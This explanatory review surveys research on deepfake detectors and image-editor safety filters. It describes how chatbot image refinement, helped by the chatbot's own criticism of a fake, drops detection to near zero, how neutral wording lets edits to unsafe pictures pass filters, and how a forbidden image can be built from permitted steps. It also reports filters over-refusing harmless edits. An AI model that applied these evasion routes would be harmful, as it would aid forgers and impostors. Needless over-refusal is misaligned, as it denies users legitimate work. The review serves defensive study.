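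Kilpatrick also defended hiding raw reasoning in the Gemini app on the grounds that very few people read it. That is a fair reason when designing an app for the general public, but the number of readers is a poor measure of the benefit, because a handful of researchers who read traces can find faults that affect everyone else. Kilpatrick said in the same reply in *Massive Regression* that he could imagine raw reasoning becoming a "critical requirement" as models do more of their work before answering.

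Companies also hide traces to prevent distillation, the training of a cheaper model to imitate a better one. Willison took this to be what OpenAI meant by competitive advantage. Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because a copied model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Hiding traces protects both the company's investment and the public, so the policy alone doesn't show which mattered more.

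VentureBeat suggested a developer mode that would restore raw traces for those who need them. This would address the complaint about debugging and keep most harmful traces away from the general public. It would do less to prevent distillation, which according to Anthropic often involves thousands of fake accounts. The company offering the mode would therefore need a reliable way to tell real developers from imitators.

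### Explanations in the ordinary answer

A user who can't see the trace can still ask the chatbot to explain itself. Anthropic says several recent Claude models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. But a chatbot can explain why a portrait looks fake by describing the portrait, without revealing anything from the trace. OpenAI even said in 2024 that it taught o1 to include useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers.

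Such an explanation may differ from the hidden reasoning, but the difference matters more to a researcher than to someone who wants to make a fake more convincing. A classifier like ReasoningShield would probably remove nothing from the explanation. The operator could have the chatbot give a verdict without reasons, but then a journalist or a worried relative would also lose the only part of the reply they could check themselves.

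## How image refinement defeats deepfake detectors

Knowing why a portrait looks fake helps a forger only if an edit can also change what a detector measures. Image refinement can change much of what a detector measures, because a chatbot's image editor usually redraws the whole picture, including the parts that look the same afterwards.

### Traces of pasting and traces of generation

Face-swap software replaces the face in a photograph or video frame and leaves the rest unchanged. Deepfake detectors exploit the mismatch between the two parts. The new face may have a faint seam around it, and resizing the face or saving the picture again can leave regular patterns that people can't see. According to *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026), early deepfakes often had inconsistent blending and an unusual mix of spatial frequencies, which describe how rapidly brightness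 changes from one pixel to the next.

If a model generated an entire picture, there is no seam between real and generated parts, so a detector measures properties of the picture as a whole. Many image generators work on a compressed version of a picture and then expand it into pixels, which leaves slight regularities throughout that a detector can look for. Another method uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to estimate the noise in the picture being checked. According to *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise*, the estimate resembles white noise if a diffusion model made the picture, but has more structure if a camera did.

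A chatbot's image editor starts from a photograph, as face-swap software does, but it generates every pixel of the result. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing the Edit* that this largely removes the local traces that forensic detectors look for and leaves the editor's own trace across the whole picture. If a forger has ChatGPT refine a face swap, the image model draws the face, neck and background together, so there may be no seam to find. In principle, an AI-image detector should then catch the fake even if a deepfake detector misses it.

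AI-image detectors seem to depend on the whole-picture trace. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested them on edited pictures that lacked most of this trace, and the detectors were right only about 55% of the time. The trace is weak evidence of deception, since harmless edits such as the one to the grandmother's garden photograph leave it too.

### The test on 100 manipulated faces

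Kim, Hwang and colleagues took 100 manipulated faces from FaceForensics++, a research collection, with 20 from each of five manipulation methods. They refined the faces with two versions of Alibaba's open Qwen editor and with three commercial editors: Flux from Black Forest Labs, OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They compared how often six detectors flagged the faces before and after refinement.

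Three of the six were deepfake detectors: GenD, M2F2-Det and a commercial service from the company Hive. The others were the AI-image detectors UnivFD and D³ and a second Hive service. Because each detector scores pictures on its own scale, the researchers also ran all six on 1,000 genuine portraits from the photo site Flickr. For each detector, they set a strict threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of those portraits and a looser one that flagged 10%.

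The table gives average detection rates, with GenD's three variants together counted as one detector. "Short instruction" means a general request that used none of the chatbots' criteria for spotting fakes, and "own criticism" means the request included a chatbot's comments on that particular face.

| Version of the faces | Deepfake detectors, 1% false alarms | Deepfake detectors, 10% | AI-image detectors, 1% | AI-image detectors, 10% |
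|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 66% | 82% | 11% | 34% |
| Older Qwen, picture kept the same | 57% | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Older Qwen, short instruction | 10% | 32% | 50% | 71% |
| Flux, short instruction | 6% | 24% | 34% | 62% |
| ChatGPT's image model, short instruction | 3% | 31% | 13% | 46% |
| ChatGPT's image model, own criticism | 1% | 22% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemini's image model, short instruction | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% |
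| Gemini's image model, own criticism | 0% | 3% | 12% | 46% |

At the strict threshold, none of GenD's three variants flagged any face that ChatGPT's or Gemini's image model had refined. Hive's deepfake service caught 85% of the faces before refinement. When the refinement request included the chatbot's own criticism, Hive caught 3% of the faces after ChatGPT's refinement and none after Gemini's. Zero detections out of 100 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, which is still low.

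With the older Qwen, deepfake detection fell and AI-image detection rose, as expected. The detection rate of Hive's AI-image service rose from 0% to 88% at the strict threshold, but UnivFD's fell from 26% to 0% on the same pictures. UnivFD was trained on images from ProGAN, a 2017 generator, so it may not recognise the traces of a modern editor.

The second kind of detector made up for much less of the loss with the commercial editors. At the strict threshold, Hive's AI-image service caught 15% of the faces that ChatGPT's image model refined using the chatbot's criticism, and 9% of Gemini's. A website that used both Hive services and blocked any image either one flagged would have caught at most 18% of the ChatGPT faces and 9% of the Gemini faces, and its false-alarm rate could have been as high as 2%.

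Having Qwen redraw a picture without changing it reduced deepfake detection much less. Detection stayed at 57% with the older version and 58% with the newer one, and few of the copies triggered the AI-image detectors. Kim, Hwang and colleagues conclude that detection fell because the edits were aimed at making the face look more natural, not because the pixels were regenerated. They did not run this control on ChatGPT or Gemini, whose editors might remove more of the old traces even when they copy a picture.

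The researchers found the same problem with AI-made pictures of general objects and scenes, not only faces. At the strict threshold, Hive's AI-image service caught 83% of these pictures before refinement, 14% after ChatGPT refined them with a short instruction, and 38% after Gemini did the same. The pictures were just as artificial as before, so the detector must have relied partly on traces of the first generator that the second one did not reproduce.

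### Whether it is still the same person

A refined deepfake is useful to an impostor only if the face still passes for the intended person. Kim, Hwang and colleagues used Amazon's face-comparison service to check whether each refined face matched the one before refinement. Gemini and Flux consistently preserved identity at high rates. The newer version of Qwen did about as well as the commercial editors and much better than the older version. ChatGPT did noticeably worse, because its image model often came closer to drawing a new face than to editing the old one. A similar service from the Chinese company Tencent produced the same ranking.

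Gemini's result is more worrying than ChatGPT's, even though their detection rates are almost the same, because some of the ChatGPT faces that passed the detectors would have been useless for impersonation. The study doesn't report how many faces both passed the detectors and kept their identity, which is the number a bank would most want to know.

The service also compared each deepfake with its refined version, not with a genuine photograph of the person. A poor face swap can match its refined version perfectly without looking much like the victim. High identity preservation means that refinement preserved the deepfake's face, but it doesn't show that the result would pass a bank's identity check.

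### What the chatbot's criticism added

Kim, Hwang and colleagues say that chatbots weaken deepfake detection by explaining what looks wrong with a face, because a user can turn the explanation into an editing request. Their results support only a weaker version of this claim. With ChatGPT's image model, the short instruction lowered average deepfake detection from 66% to 3%, and the chatbot's criticism lowered it to 1%, so the short instruction accounts for 63 of the 65 percentage points. With Gemini, it accounts for the full 66-point drop.

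This comparison is difficult because detection can't fall below zero. If a short instruction already defeats almost every detector, a better one can't lower detection much further. At the looser threshold, where detection was higher, the criticism lowered average detection of ChatGPT's faces from 31% to 22%. M2F2-Det dropped from 29% to 17%, and Hive's deepfake service from 65% to 50%. With 100 faces, differences of this size are close to the limit of what chance could produce, though both detectors' rates fell.

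The researchers also tried a longer general instruction based on the flaws that chatbots mention most often. At the strict threshold, the detection rate stayed at 3% for ChatGPT and rose from 0% to 2% for Gemini. It fell from 10% to 6% for the older Qwen model but rose from 2% to 13% for the newer one. The researchers think the newer model took the instruction too literally and exaggerated fine detail, which made its forgeries easier to detect.

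The researchers tested criticism of each face only with ChatGPT and Gemini. Testing it with Flux and the older Qwen would have been most informative, because their images remained easier to detect and criticism might have made a clear difference. Criticism also preserved identity slightly less well than the longer general instruction, which is a small drawback for the forger. This may be because it drew attention to features that face-recognition systems also use.

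If OpenAI had withheld every comment on these faces but left its image editor unchanged, average detection at the strict threshold would have been 3% instead of 1%, and users would have lost access to the chatbot's reasons. Hiding explanations might help more with a weaker editor or a better detector, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to protect current deepfake detectors.

### What a looser threshold costs

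Hive's AI-image service detected 15% of the ChatGPT-refined faces when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images, and 93% when set to wrongly flag 10%. If a website received 100 of these fakes and 9,900 genuine portraits, the first setting would catch 15 fakes and wrongly flag 99 genuine portraits, while the second would catch 93 fakes and wrongly flag 990.

| False-alarm rate | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine portraits flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
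|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 85 | 99 | 13% |
| 10% | 93 | 7 | 990 | 9% |

The looser threshold catches 78 more fakes but wrongly flags 891 more genuine portraits, or about 11 for each extra fake. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A bank that asks for a second document may accept inconveniencing 11 honest customers to stop one impostor, but a newspaper that discards flagged pictures would lose a lot of genuine evidence. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of the traces that image generators leave, also points out that a detector's false accusation can harm a real person.

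The jump from 15% to 93% shows that the detector could still partly distinguish the refined faces from genuine portraits. It scored most of the refined faces higher than at least 90% of the genuine portraits, but not higher than 99% of them. The strict threshold is also somewhat unreliable because it depends on only ten pictures, 1% of the 1,000 portraits. A different set of 1,000 portraits could have changed the threshold, and therefore the 15% figure.

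The website could ask people to review the flagged pictures. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, 153 participants correctly judged 71.6% of genuine photographs and 63.8% of AI-edited ones. If reviewers did as well on the 1,083 pictures flagged at the looser threshold, they would confirm about 59 of the 93 fakes and wrongly reject about 281 of the 990 genuine portraits. This is better than rejecting everything the detector flags, but it would let through about a third of the flagged fakes.

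Even that estimate may be optimistic, because it assumes that people and detectors make unrelated mistakes. In the same study, participants' accuracy fell to 56.2% on pictures that lacked most of the whole-picture trace. Those pictures had also defeated the detectors, so reviewers can't be relied on to catch the fakes that a detector misses.

In all these figures, a genuine portrait means one that nobody has edited with AI. Kim, Hwang and colleagues did not test genuine portraits edited with the same tools. If many customers use ChatGPT to improve the lighting in their own photographs, an AI-image detector could flag a large share of those photographs. The bank would then need another way to tell retouching from fraud.

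### How far the results carry over

FaceForensics++ dates from 2019, and its fakes come from video frames. GenD and M2F2-Det were both trained on this collection, so the 66% starting point probably overstates how well they work in general. Detectors often do badly on fakes from sources that weren't in their training data, and a face swap made with current software might get past them without any refinement.

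The genuine portraits came from a different source and were sharper than the video frames. The researchers reasonably wanted genuine pictures comparable in quality to the refined ones, but this meant that the unrefined fakes differed from the genuine portraits in quality as well as authenticity. Refinement reduced both differences, so some of the fall in detection may come from improved quality rather than the loss of manipulation traces.

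The researchers sent the faces to the commercial editors through APIs, so no conversation carried over from one face to the next. A person using the ChatGPT or Gemini app might get different results, since an app can take earlier messages into account and may have extra checks. The editors are also from late 2025. OpenAI has since released several new image models, and the experiment can't show whether their pictures are easier or harder to detect.

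The researchers also did not test human viewers, although they suggest that refinement makes people more likely to accept a fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on people in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, but they used AI-made faces instead of refined deepfakes. Their 524 participants judged single portraits, some genuine and some made by one of five generators. Before any training, two groups were correct about 75% and 82% of the time when the fakes came from GPT-5, compared with only 57% and 58% for StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020.

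So newer generators are not always better at fooling people. Guo and colleagues think GPT-5's faces were easier to spot partly because they looked too polished. A short course on the typical flaws in GPT-5's pictures raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, while a general course on AI-made faces produced no significant improvement. Five months later, accuracy had not declined significantly among the 342 people who returned. But a refined deepfake starts from a real scene and a real head, so it may look less polished and be harder to recognise.

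### Detectors trained on edited pictures

If refined pictures differ from everything a detector was trained on, an obvious remedy is to train it on them. Nguyen and colleagues retrained three forensic detectors, TruFor, MVSS-Net and PIM, on 10,000 photographs edited by Google's Nano Banana, each paired with its original. These detectors look for signs that someone has altered part of a photograph. The edits ranged from removing an object to changing a person's age, but did not include face swaps.

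They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random edited picture a higher score than a random genuine one:

AUC = P(score of edited picture > score of genuine picture)

Before retraining, the three detectors scored between 43% and 57%, on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. After retraining, they scored between 98.7% and 100%, and did equally well on types of edit that were not in the training data.

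This success did not carry over to other editors. The table shows AUC for the three detectors and for a small vision-language model that Nguyen and colleagues trained to judge whether an image was edited and mark the edited area. The first two columns use edits of the same photographs, and the other two use a separate collection.

| Retrained detector | Nano Banana | Qwen-Image-Edit | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image |
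|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 94.1% | 41.2% | 50.9% | 46.9% |
| MVSS-Net | 100.0% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 60.1% |
| PIM | 93.2% | 70.3% | 55.9% | 50.2% |
| Vision-language model | 78.8% | 66.9% | 58.0% | 49.4% |

On OpenAI's GPT Image, most of these scores are no better than guessing. MVSS-Net had the best result on Nano Banana Pro, a newer model, and usually scored the edits as more likely to be fake than the genuine photographs. But at its existing threshold it flagged only 18.2% of the edits, with no false alarms. A company could lower the threshold for the new model, but only if it knew about the model and had examples of its pictures.

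Nguyen and colleagues also found out why retraining had worked so well on Nano Banana. TruFor had mostly learned to recognise a trace in the editor's output, rather than the edits themselves. The researchers took 630 edited pictures and put the original content back in the edited area, leaving the editor's output everywhere else. These pictures no longer contained an edit, yet TruFor still distinguished them from the original photographs with an AUC of 82.4%. When the pictures contained the edit but not the rest of the editor's output, the AUC was only 71.9%. The trace may come from the way the model redraws pictures, from the invisible watermark Google adds, or both.

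More training data helped only a little. Training on five times as many edits raised the vision-language model's AUC on Qwen's edits from 66.9% to 72.1%, but lowered it on edits by OpenAI's older DALL·E 2 from 48.0% to 43.9%. The researchers also added pictures with the edit undone, labelled as genuine, to reduce the model's reliance on the editor's trace. This improved the result on Qwen by about three points, but the model still detected the trace almost as well as before.

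The vision-language model was worse at detecting deepfakes when it had to give reasons. Its AUC on the main test was 93.1% when it gave only a verdict and a location, but 53.1% when it had to write out its reasoning first. Putting the verdict before the reasoning and giving the verdict more weight in training raised the AUC to 87.2%. A developer who wants a detector to explain its verdicts may have to accept more mistakes.

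*GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to detect AI-made pictures and to repair their visible flaws. The model learned to make repairs from more than 10,000 flawed pictures and corrected versions made by Nano Banana Pro. Learning to repair seems to have helped with detection. The full system was 98.8% accurate on ordinary AI-made pictures, compared with 96.4% for a version trained only to detect them.

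That accuracy figure doesn't cover repaired pictures, which are the ones that matter here. Xu and colleagues trained the system to describe repaired pictures as normal and free of flaws so that it would learn when to stop repairing. But those pictures are still AI-made, and the detector shares most of its network with the repair tool, so this training may make the detector worse at catching them.

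Training detectors more broadly and combining them are more promising than specialising in one editor, but neither has solved the problem. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) found that seven recent detectors did much worse under known attacks. Training on more varied subjects and on images from several high-quality generators made them more robust, even without examples of the attacks. The *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) had more than 500 registered participants, and most of the final entries combined several models. The organisers reported substantial progress but did not consider the problem solved.

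Pictures that have circulated online remain difficult for detectors to classify. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested 24 detector configurations on examples that included edited photographs. Twenty classified a picture of a real flyover in Mumbai as real after someone had added a stuck bus, and 22 made the same mistake with a picture of altered clothing. Twenty-three did so with low-resolution footage that someone had sharpened with AI, which gave a person clear facial features that the original did not show. Nobody had swapped a face, but a viewer could still have identified the wrong person.

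## Filters that read the request but overlook the picture

A request to sharpen a blurry picture would pass a filter that checks only the text, because the wording is harmless and stays the same whether the user uploads a birthday photograph or a terrorist group's recruitment poster. With the poster, the chatbot would be improving propaganda.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street beating and wants to brighten it, blur the victim's face, or make the attack look heroic. An operator would probably allow the blurring and refuse to glorify the attack, and might also refuse to brighten the photograph. A prompt filter could catch the request to glorify the attack, but the other two requests look harmless without the picture. An image filter that blocked the photograph would stop all three edits, including the blurring.

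An operator who wants to refuse the brightening but allow the blurring needs a check that considers the instruction and the picture together. Running both filters and blocking whatever either one flags isn't enough, because the brightening goes ahead if the image filter passes the photograph. If the filter blocks the photograph, it also stops the blurring, and the victim's face stays visible.

### How EditSafetyBench works

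Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, built the benchmark EditSafetyBench to measure how much the words and the picture each affect a system's decision. They took 660 pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection of pictures labelled safe or unsafe in 11 risk categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Each category contributed 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures, half of them made by people and half by AI.

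To get clear cases, the researchers scored the pictures with OpenAI's Moderation API and chose the lowest-scoring safe pictures and the highest-scoring unsafe ones in each category. The unsafe pictures averaged 0.326 and the safe ones 0.001.

They then wrote nine instructions general enough to fit any picture and paired every picture with all nine, which made 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral requests to improve the quality, lighting or framing. Three aimed to reduce harm by obscuring sensitive or identifying content, and three stated a harmful intent, such as amplifying harmful content. Since safe and unsafe pictures had identical instructions, any consistent difference in how a system treated them must be due to the pictures.

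The researchers sent all the pairs to four systems, for a total of 23,760 runs. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana), OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen editor, which they ran both through Alibaba's API and on their own computers. They counted a request as blocked if the system refused it or kept returning an error after repeated attempts. They summarised the results in three measures.

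| Measure | Blocked share of | Better if | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API | Qwen, own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe over-refusal | Neutral edits to safe pictures and harm-reducing edits to any picture | Lower | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Unsafe intent refusal | Edits with stated harmful intent, to any picture | Higher | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Unsafe neutral refusal | Neutral edits to unsafe pictures | Higher | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |

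Gemini and GPT blocked most edit requests that stated a harmful intent, but fewer than a quarter of neutral requests to edit unsafe pictures. The downloaded Qwen model made every edit, so any blocking by Alibaba's API must have come from the checks around the model.

### The effect of the wording and the picture

The block rates for each combination of picture and instruction show more clearly what each system responded to.

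| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Harm-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Harmful intent | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Harm-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Harmful intent | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

With a safe picture, changing the instruction from neutral to harmful raised the block rate by about 76 percentage points for Gemini and 75 for GPT. With a neutral instruction, changing the picture from safe to unsafe raised it by less than 14 points for Gemini and about 16 for GPT. When the instruction stated a harmful intent, changing the picture shifted the block rate by only 0.4 points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT.

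Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the systems already blocked more than 80% of these requests on safe pictures. Even if unsafe pictures had reduced the remaining approvals by the same proportion as they did for neutral edits, block rates would have risen by only about two points for Gemini and three for GPT. The low block rates for neutral edits to unsafe pictures are stronger evidence that the systems responded mainly to the wording of the request.

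OpenAI's moderation tool gave neutral edits of unsafe pictures a higher average risk score (0.195) than harmful instructions with safe pictures (0.113), yet Gemini allowed 75.8% of the neutral edits and 13.1% of the harmful instructions. The tool's score is also an imperfect measure of harm. Unsafe pictures averaged 0.326 on their own, so adding a neutral instruction lowered the average by 40%. Evidently, a filter can score the words and picture together and still give the picture too little weight.

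Some of the text filtering was also crude. GPT refused one of the three harmful instructions every time but allowed another a third of the time, although the moderation tool gave both the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to particular words instead of the meaning.

They also suggest that Alibaba's API has a basic text filter, but their figures point to a picture filter. The API blocked 11% to 12% of edits to unsafe pictures and about 2% of edits to safe ones, whatever the instruction. Gemini and GPT had roughly the opposite problem, since they overlooked the picture.

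These results don't describe the full chatbots. The tests used APIs with default settings, so no chat model could decline or rewrite the request first, and gpt-image-1-mini is a smaller, cheaper model than OpenAI's main image models. The nine general instructions also don't cover specific edits, such as the changes of clothing that newspapers have tested on public chatbots.

### From blocked requests to harmful pictures

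EditSafetyBench records whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the pictures themselves. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful images and turned each one into several kinds of request. One was a text-only request for the image. Another asked for an edit to an uploaded picture, where the picture and the instruction each seemed harmless but together could produce a harmful result.

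Three AI models judged the results, and their average ratings closely matched those of three human reviewers. Gemini 2.5 produced a harmful picture for 51.6% of the edit requests and 44.0% of the text-only requests. For GPT-5 the figures were 29.0% and 26.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Alibaba's open Qwen-Image showed the opposite pattern, with 57.4% for edits and 73.1% for text-only requests. Editing is therefore not always riskier than generating a picture from scratch, but filters designed for written requests leave many harmful edits unblocked.

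Lee and colleagues also found that when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 refused to make a picture, a system-level block always stopped the request, whereas with text the model itself often declined. So for pictures, users of these two systems depended heavily on the filters around the model.

### Sexual content and the other categories

The filters mostly overlooked the content of uploaded pictures, but sexual pictures were the main exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures in the sexual category and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. Even Alibaba's API, which allowed nearly everything else, blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures.

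Sexual content was one of 11 categories but accounted for between 43% and 52% of the total difference in how each of these three systems treated safe and unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the maturity of nudity classifiers, which websites have used for more than a decade. That seems likely, since nudity is usually visible in the picture, whereas whether a photograph of a flag or a crowd is hateful can depend on the setting. Checking uploads is therefore technically feasible, at least for content that a classifier can recognise without much context.

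GPT allowed slightly more edits to unsafe hate pictures (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). This small gap could be chance, but it suggests that the picture had little influence. For unsafe political pictures, GPT allowed 70.4% of edits and Gemini allowed 34.8%.

Anyone reading the companies' published rules would have expected the opposite. Of the three policies the researchers surveyed, only OpenAI's explicitly prohibited political content, and Google's didn't mention it. A company's published policy is therefore a poor guide to what its filters will block, at least for political content.

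### Blocking requests to hide harmful material

Gemini and GPT each blocked about one in five requests to obscure sensitive material in an unsafe picture. Someone who wanted to blur an injured person before sharing a news photograph could therefore be left with only the original. Both systems blocked neutral edits to the same pictures about as often, as one would expect if separate filters checked the picture and the words.

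Both systems also blocked some harmless edits to safe pictures. Many of these pictures had risk-related themes. For example, the safe pictures in the violence category came from a collection about violence. To test whether the theme mattered, the researchers tried the same nine instructions on 200 ordinary photographs from MagicBrush, a collection made for training image editors. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the neutral and harm-reducing edits to these photographs, and GPT blocked 0.7%.

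The paper compares these rates with the overall over-refusal rates of 14.0% and 11.5%, but the overall rates include requests to obscure content in unsafe pictures. For safe pictures alone, the rates were 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT. The difference from ordinary photographs is smaller than the paper implies but still considerable, so what the pictures showed must have had some effect on whether the systems refused.

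GPT was also more likely to let a harmful instruction through when the photograph had nothing to do with the risk. It blocked 81.5% of harmful instructions with the benchmark's safe pictures but only 68.5% with the ordinary photographs, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. A system that judges the instruction and the picture together should consider what the edit would add, because an edit can make even a harmless photograph harmful.

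### Whether to refuse a neutral edit at all

Yang and colleagues treat refusing a neutral edit to an unsafe picture as an advantage but acknowledge that this is debatable. The case for refusing is that improving a harmful picture, such as by sharpening a hate poster, makes it more useful to someone who wants to spread it, and the company that improved it can hardly deny playing a part. Refusing is also simple because the operator doesn't have to guess why the user wants the edit.

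The case for allowing the edit is that the picture already exists and brightening it may not create new harm. A newspaper may need to correct the exposure of a war photograph, and a victim of violence may need a clear picture of an injury for the police. Refusing the edit does not remove the original from circulation, and anyone with ordinary editing software can make the same change.

The benchmark's definition of unsafe makes a high refusal rate even harder to defend. Its categories come from the 2022 content policy that OpenAI wrote for an early image generator. The political category includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and the health category includes sick people. A system that blocked every neutral edit in these categories would get a perfect score, but it might refuse to crop a photograph of a demonstration or brighten one of a hospital patient.

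Both arguments are sound for some pictures. No operator should improve sexual images of children, whatever the instruction, but a general ban on correcting the brightness of violent photographs would greatly harm journalism and do little for safety. A children's drawing app could reasonably be stricter than a news picture desk. The 24.2% and 22.4% block rates therefore show how little the systems took pictures into account, but not how many of the allowed edits were mistakes. To count those mistakes, the researchers would have had to decide which edits each category should permit.

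### Image filters that follow a written policy

If the right decision depends on the operator, a filter with fixed categories won't be enough. Yang and colleagues suggest combining two parts. The first would be an image filter that takes the operator's written policy as input, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the filter. The second would take the user's intent into account, allowing edits that obscure harm and blocking those that amplify it.

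*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a filter of the first kind. The user describes the forbidden categories in words and can add a few written examples for any new ones. On the researchers' own two test sets, SafeVision classified 92.0% and 91.3% of the pictures correctly, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It took about 0.3 seconds per picture, while GPT-4o took five.

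On UnsafeBench, the source of EditSafetyBench's pictures, SafeVision's accuracy was 71.4% and GPT-4o's was 70.3%. SafeVision's large lead on the other two sets may therefore be partly due to their similarity to its training data. But it is about 16 times as fast as GPT-4o, which matters to a company that checks billions of pictures a week.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether filters follow a changed policy. They used Nano Banana to turn unsafe pictures into safe ones that looked almost the same, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled about sixty of these pairs under five policies, which ranged from allowing everything to forbidding even a kiss.

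Their own filter first learned to describe harmful details in pictures, then to judge them through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts under a stated policy. This made it much better at recognising harmful pictures, raising its F1 score on UnsafeBench from 41.7% to 72.2%. But it hardly improved at applying a different policy. On the five-policy test, the best version scored 49.4%, compared with 48.7% for the untrained base model. In another experiment, a model trained by example on the most permissive policy then called every picture safe under all five.

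### Testing a change of policy on the same picture

A filter can get a respectable F1 score while ignoring the policy, provided that most of the policies agree. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, therefore introduced a stricter measure. They combined 265 pictures with different policies to make 2,000 cases, and looked for pairs of cases in which one policy allowed a picture and another forbade it. For each picture and risk category they calculated:

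score = pairs with both verdicts correct / all such pairs

The Policy Shift Score is the average of these scores. A filter that blocked everything would judge half the cases in these pairs correctly but score 0%, because it would never get both verdicts in a pair right. Random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows average results on policies similar to those in the new filter's training data and on unfamiliar ones.

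| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piao and colleagues' filter, reinforcement learning only | 51.0% | 4.0% | 0.15 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

The first filter's score is far below random guessing because it nearly always gave the same verdict under both policies. It responded to the picture and largely ignored the text, which is the opposite of the weakness Gemini and GPT had in EditSafetyBench. Nudity and violence were easier for many models than privacy, brands or regulated goods, where the policy's exceptions matter more.

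PolicyShiftGuard did better mainly because of how Song and colleagues trained it. They showed it the same picture under a policy that forbade it and a policy that allowed it, and added this penalty:

L = max(0, m − [s(forbidden) − s(allowed)])

Here s is the filter's score for "unsafe" under each policy, and m is the smallest acceptable difference between the two scores. If m is 1 and the score is only 0.4 higher under the forbidding policy, the penalty is 0.6, and it falls to zero once the difference reaches 1. A filter that ignored the policy would give both cases the same score and always receive the full penalty. Without this part of the training, the model's average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, even though the training examples were the same.

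The method should suit image editing too, because a developer could pair the same photograph with two instructions, one to obscure the harm and one to amplify it. But none of these three studies tested filters on edit instructions, so their scores don't show how well the method would work for editing. PolicyShiftGuard was also less accurate on unfamiliar policies (69.9%) than on familiar ones (86.3%), and people averaged 89%.

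### Judging the instruction and the picture together

The filter in *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what an image editor needs. Developed at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, it takes the user's text, any pictures and the current policy together. Its training data included cases in which the text and the picture each seemed harmless but together revealed a harmful purpose.

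On a test set of attacks that included such cases, the largest version of SingGuard caught 92% of the harmful requests, and 89% of its flags were correct. Piao and colleagues' filter caught 43%, and the older GuardReasoner-VL caught 37%. LLaVAShield caught 98%, but only 59% of its flags were correct, so it would block many more harmless requests than SingGuard.

These results show that a filter can learn to combine words and pictures, but they may overstate how well it would do elsewhere. Bai and colleagues built both the filter and the test set, using similar methods. The mid-sized version caught only 67% of the harmful requests, while the smallest caught 92%, so the ability doesn't always improve with size. The requests were also questions to a chatbot about pictures, not instructions to edit them. And when a new rule forbade something normally allowed, SingGuard applied it correctly in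 only 57% of cases at best.

OpenAI tested the full safety stack of ChatGPT Images 2.5, including a check that examines pictures and prompts together, on requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. The two versions of the new model showed users a forbidden picture in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the image models had changed along with the checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

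The system card doesn't give the number of test prompts that included an uploaded picture, so even a large improvement in edits might have had little effect on the total. EditSafetyBench used an older OpenAI model, and neither source can show whether the joint check catches more harmful edits or lets more people obscure what they want to keep private.

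## Harm assembled from requests that each look harmless

A check applied to an instruction together with its picture still covers only one edit. Users often make several edits in a row, and OpenAI advertised Images 2.5 as following instructions "more reliably across multiple turns". A user can therefore reach a forbidden picture through a series of permitted edits, or end up with an ordinary-looking picture whose purpose is clear only from earlier messages.

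### One message, one conversation, one account

Suppose an operator forbids pictures that combine three features, A, B and C, but allows any two of them together. A user asks for a picture with A, then adds B, then adds C. A prompt filter that receives one message at a time correctly allows each request, because none breaks a rule by itself. Only a check that covers the whole conversation can detect that the third request completes the forbidden combination.

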